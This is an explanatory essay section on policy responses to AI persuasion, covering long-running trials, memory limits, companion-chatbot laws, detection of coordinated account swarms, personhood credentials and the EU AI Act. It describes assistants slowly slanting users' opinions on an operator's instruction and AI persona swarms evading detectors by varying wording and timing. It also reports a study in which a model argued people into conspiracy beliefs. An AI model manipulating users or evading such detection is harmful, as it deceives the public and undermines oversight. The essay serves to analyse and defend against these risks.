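### Testing for slow influence

A model can pass a test of one conversation even if it would change people's views a lot over several years. In the earlier example of an assistant that shifts its users' ratings by 0.1 points a month, no affordable experiment could detect the change after one session, and the model would count as safe under a threshold that requires a substantial change. A short test also can't show whether trust grows, whether the effects add up or whether they spread between friends.

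A test of slow influence would have to run for perhaps a year. Researchers would randomly assign consenting users to the new assistant, an older one or a version without memory, and let them use it as usual. A separate organisation would survey everyone, so that the assistant could not affect the answers, and survey them again after the trial ended to see whether any changes in opinion lasted. The researchers would need to name the main questions in advance, because if they tested 100 opinions at the usual 5% significance level, about five would appear to have shifted by chance even if the assistant had no effect.

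After a year, the shift in the example would reach 1.2 points. On the earlier assumptions about survey ratings, about 2,500 people in each group would be enough to detect it. To include what people pass on to one another, researchers would have to assign whole communities. Members of a community resemble each other, so the number of people needed rises by a factor of

1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*

where *n* is the number of participants in each community and *ρ* is the share of the remaining variation that lies between communities. With 100 people in each and *ρ* at 0.05, the factor is 5.95. The trial would then need nearly 15,000 people in each group.

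Large companies have that many users, and they already compare versions of their products. Time is the greater difficulty, since a company might replace the model two or three times before a year-long test ended. It could release each new model and keep a small random group of volunteers on the older version for comparison. The test would then detect a slant only after it had begun to spread, but that is much better than missing it entirely. Testing versions the company would offer anyway also avoids the ethical problem of deliberately slanting someone's assistant for a year.

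### Memory and access to stored data

Limiting an assistant's memory would remove some of what makes a long relationship with it different from a short one. The assistant could forget personal details after a set time, or keep a memory of someone's divorce out of conversations about politics. There is reasonable evidence that this would make some models less sycophantic. It is not known whether it would make them less persuasive, because nobody has shown that years of memory make an AI more persuasive. The drawback is that users might have to explain their circumstances repeatedly.

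Users could also inspect what the system has stored. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to see their personal data and, in many cases, to have it erased. The woman in the opening example could find the note about her mother's illness and delete it. But she would not learn from it whether the operator had told the assistant to raise doubts about the nuclear plant, because that instruction is not about her.

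The same regulation lets people transfer data they have provided from one company to another, which makes it easier to leave. European regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred about a person, so an assistant's own notes may not transfer. If everything did transfer, the next operator would start with a full profile.

### Rules for companions

Two American state laws and a set of Chinese rules apply to chatbots that people use for company. The details of the Chinese rules below come from the draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025.

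| Rules | In force since | Main requirements | Bearing on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; remind users that the companion isn't human, at the start and every three hours of continued use | Only through the reminder |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Disclose the AI where a reasonable person could think it human; have a suicide protocol; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Only through the disclosure |
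| China's rules on human-like services | 15 July 2026 | In the draft: a reminder after two hours, an easy exit and a way to delete conversations | The draft banned emotional manipulation and leading users into unreasonable decisions |

Neither American law limits what a companion may try to persuade its user of. Both respond mainly to cases of self-harm. An earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people talking, but legislators removed that part. The timed reminders also miss short, regular conversations, the pattern that matters most for slow influence. Someone could talk with an assistant for ten minutes every morning for six years without any session reaching the three-hour mark.

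The Chinese draft came much closer to addressing the subject. It prohibited providers from designing services to replace people's social lives or control their psychology. It also required training data to be consistent with "core socialist values", so it restrained companies while giving the state a say in the services' slant. A government that might use AI persuasion itself has little reason to protect people from its own influence.

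### Finding accounts that work together

To find an AI swarm, investigators look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. Suppose 1,000 accounts each share ten links, chosen independently and at random from the same 1,000 links. Among the 499,500 possible pairs of accounts, about 42 pairs would have three or more links in common by chance. A pair with five in common would appear by chance in fewer than one in 250 groups of this size, so investigators who found several such pairs would have good reason to look closer.

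Real people don't choose links independently, which makes the calculation less clear-cut. Thousands may share the same article on the day a reactor leaks, for example. Investigators therefore combine several signs, such as the wording and timing of posts and the accounts they promote. AI can weaken each of these signs by varying its personas. If each persona also found its own sources, the number of links they have in common would fall to what chance predicts.

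The personas' common aim is harder to disguise, because personas that never push in the same direction are useless to an operator. Schroeder and colleagues propose software that tracks topics as they develop and flags when a cluster of accounts changes tone or position together. An operator could respond by spreading the change over months, but this would make the campaign slower and less able to react to events. Such software may therefore reduce coordination even when it doesn't find the accounts.

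Coordinated accounts may also leave signs that never appear in a post, such as a shared payment card, batch of phone numbers or network address. Model companies can see the requests that produced the text, and platforms can see who received it, so they could find more by sharing information than by working alone.

Even a detector with a low error rate can wrongly accuse many people. One that wrongly flagged 0.1% of a platform's 300 million real users would accuse 300,000 of them. Schroeder and colleagues call for independent audits of such systems and suggest optional "AI shields", software on the user's device that labels suspicious posts and lets the user hide them. Labels let readers decide what to do about a post, but a mistaken label can still damage an innocent person's reputation.

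### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Platforms could avoid some of this guesswork by asking for proof that a person is behind each account. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues describe how this could work without revealing names. An issuer checks once that somebody is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, then gives them one. The person can then use cryptography to prove to a website that they hold a credential without showing which. Each website sees a different code, so two websites can't easily tell that they share a user.

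Credentials would limit the number of personas but not what each account posts. A person with a valid credential could let an AI write everything, or rent the credential out. In the earlier example, an operator needed 334 personas to make up a quarter of a forum with 1,000 real members. If people rented out their credentials for $20 a month (an invented price), the operator would pay $6,680 a month. That would deter a hobbyist but not a government. Credentials also wouldn't have stopped Dark Clark, because its researchers were real people.

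How much privacy people lose depends on the first check. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people have no formal identity documents, that biometric checks such as face or iris scans carry privacy risks, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. A government that issued the credentials could refuse them to its critics. Even with a sound design, people who need to speak anonymously would have to trust that the issuer kept no record linking them to their posts.

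Schroeder and colleagues prioritize regulating the market that sells fake followers and ready-made campaigns. UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* proposes reducing the money people can make from fake engagement. Neither measure would require ordinary users to identify themselves.

### An observatory for influence campaigns

Each company now investigates mostly its own service and decides what to publish. Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, backed by the United Nations, to bring the evidence together. Platforms and model companies would send it anonymised signs of coordination, and research groups would add reports from the public. The observatory would issue quick warnings, rank incidents by likely harm and by how sure it was of the source, and keep a searchable public database.

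The database might be the most useful part. Researchers now depend on scattered announcements that use different measures, and a common record would let them compare campaigns and responses across countries. The ranking by harm would be much harder to do well, since hardly anyone has measured whether covert campaigns change opinions.

The proposed board would include delegates from member states, independent technologists and civil-society groups. Some of those states run influence operations and might try to block findings about themselves. The Observatory would also rely on companies to take part, so it could easily miss a slanted assistant whose owner did not want to share the evidence.

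### Models that anyone can download

Many of these controls depend on a company that runs the model and can refuse requests or close accounts. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can train it to stop refusing requests and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do. The groups that used Chinese models to run fake accounts in 2026 did not need a provider's permission for each post.

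Open models are useful because outsiders can inspect them for slant, small firms can build on them, and users can keep their conversations away from any large company. Banning them would also do nothing about copies already in circulation. In the levers study, a small open model trained to persuade did about as well as a version of GPT-4o, so an operator doesn't need the most advanced system.

The remaining limit is control over distribution. An operator with an open model still needs accounts, phone numbers and an audience, and platforms can make these harder to get. This is one reason to put more effort into detecting coordination than into detecting AI text.

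### Disclosure and the ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act sets the broadest legal limits on AI persuasion. Article 5, in force since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

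The ban applies only if a technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and, as Akbulut and colleagues note, causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that used carefully chosen true facts to move each user's view of a nuclear plant by two points would probably not clearly meet any of these conditions, even if those shifts decided a referendum. The article covers harm to groups as well as individuals, so a regulator could try to add up many small effects, but it would need evidence that researchers have rarely managed to collect.

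Most of Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. That exception protects newspapers that use AI responsibly, but it might also cover articles like those of Bogus Bylines, which passed through real editors. Disclosure also has limited value, since people who know they are talking to an AI still change their minds.

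American law places few limits on AI canvassing, and most states don't require campaigns to disclose it. California is a partial exception. Since July 2019 it has prohibited using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote. But the law defines "online" in terms of public websites and apps, so it may not cover text messages. More than half the states regulate deceptive AI media in elections, but those laws mainly cover fabricated images, video and audio. Federal rules require prior consent for many calls that use an AI-generated voice, but restrict political texts much less.

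### Warnings, friends and second opinions

People can also prepare for persuasion. "Pre-bunking" shows them a manipulative technique before they meet it, so that they might recognise it later. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short pre-bunking videos as adverts on YouTube and found that viewers became about 5% better at identifying the techniques. The method is cheap and can reach millions, but it is better suited to crude propaganda than to an assistant that offers dozens of plausible facts and uses no recognisable trick.

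Warnings can also do harm. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that operators can spread more doubt by exploiting the alertness that pre-bunking creates. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a co-author, told UBC Computer Science that less trust in unknown voices could strengthen celebrities' influence and make it harder for grassroots messages to get through.

Friends outside a subculture offer another kind of protection. In the linear model of a group, the social multiplier is 2 when people give a weight of 0.5 to their community's average. If half of that weight went to outsiders whom the AI had not influenced, the multiplier would fall to 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.3. Such friends may also be the first to point out that someone's views have changed. But they can also spread the influence outside the subculture, and no policy can give people friends. Public places, clubs and workplaces that mix people have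 many other benefits, and they may add a little of this protection.

People can consult a second assistant more easily than they can find a second circle of friends. A second assistant helps most when it comes from a different maker, uses different sources and makes different mistakes. If the slants of three assistants had a correlation of 0.8, they would count as only about 1.2 independent ones under the formula for correlated errors. Users may also stop at whichever answer they like best. Asking each assistant for the strongest case against its own answer would give them more to compare.

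### AI that corrects false beliefs

A measure that made AI unpersuasive would also remove some benefits. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the AI's claims as true.

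This effect lasted better than those in most political persuasion experiments. The reason may be that people seldom hear a detailed answer to the particular evidence that convinced them, and that once they do, the evidence no longer convinces them. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment also shows that an AI can correct economic misconceptions.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. A version without safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version produced similar results. A later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

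That last result suggests regulating accuracy instead of persuasiveness. Such rules should work best on questions where the evidence clearly favours one side. They would help less in a dispute over a nuclear plant, where the AI's operator could find plenty of accurate facts for either side and leave out the rest.

Schroeder and colleagues would allow defensive AI agents to answer manipulation with accurate information, provided that humans supervise the agents and everything they post is clearly labeled. They want the agents to act only where somebody has detected manipulation, because a flood of well-meant AI posts could also drown out people. Whoever controls the agents would also decide what needs correcting, and could use them to run an influence campaign of their own.

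### The objection from free speech

Persuasion is a normal part of politics, and most of it is lawful. A rule against persuasive AI could stop a small campaign from using AI to answer voters' questions, while a rich campaign could hire staff to do the same. It could also stop voters from getting AI's help with a ballot that no newspaper has covered. If officials decided which persuasion counted as manipulation, they would be tempted to target their opponents first.

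American courts take this objection seriously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the right to hand out anonymous political leaflets, which makes it harder to defend any law requiring people to identify themselves before posting. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive AI election content. He held that one violated freedom of speech and that the other conflicted with a federal law protecting platforms.

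The objection is stronger against rules about what an AI may argue than against rules about who is speaking. If an operator is banned from posing as 300 invented neighbours, it can still make the same case under its own name. Rules that require an AI canvasser to be disclosed or a system prompt to be publicly recorded also don't restrict what the AI says. Even these rules have drawbacks, because detectors make mistakes and some people have good reasons to hide their identity.

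Company policies raise a similar problem. A private company may generally refuse to write campaign texts, and its refusal is not government censorship. But if most people get their information through three or four assistants, the companies that own them decide much of what can be said with AI's help. One of these companies could restrict others' use of its assistant for persuasion, citing safety, while still using it to persuade people itself.
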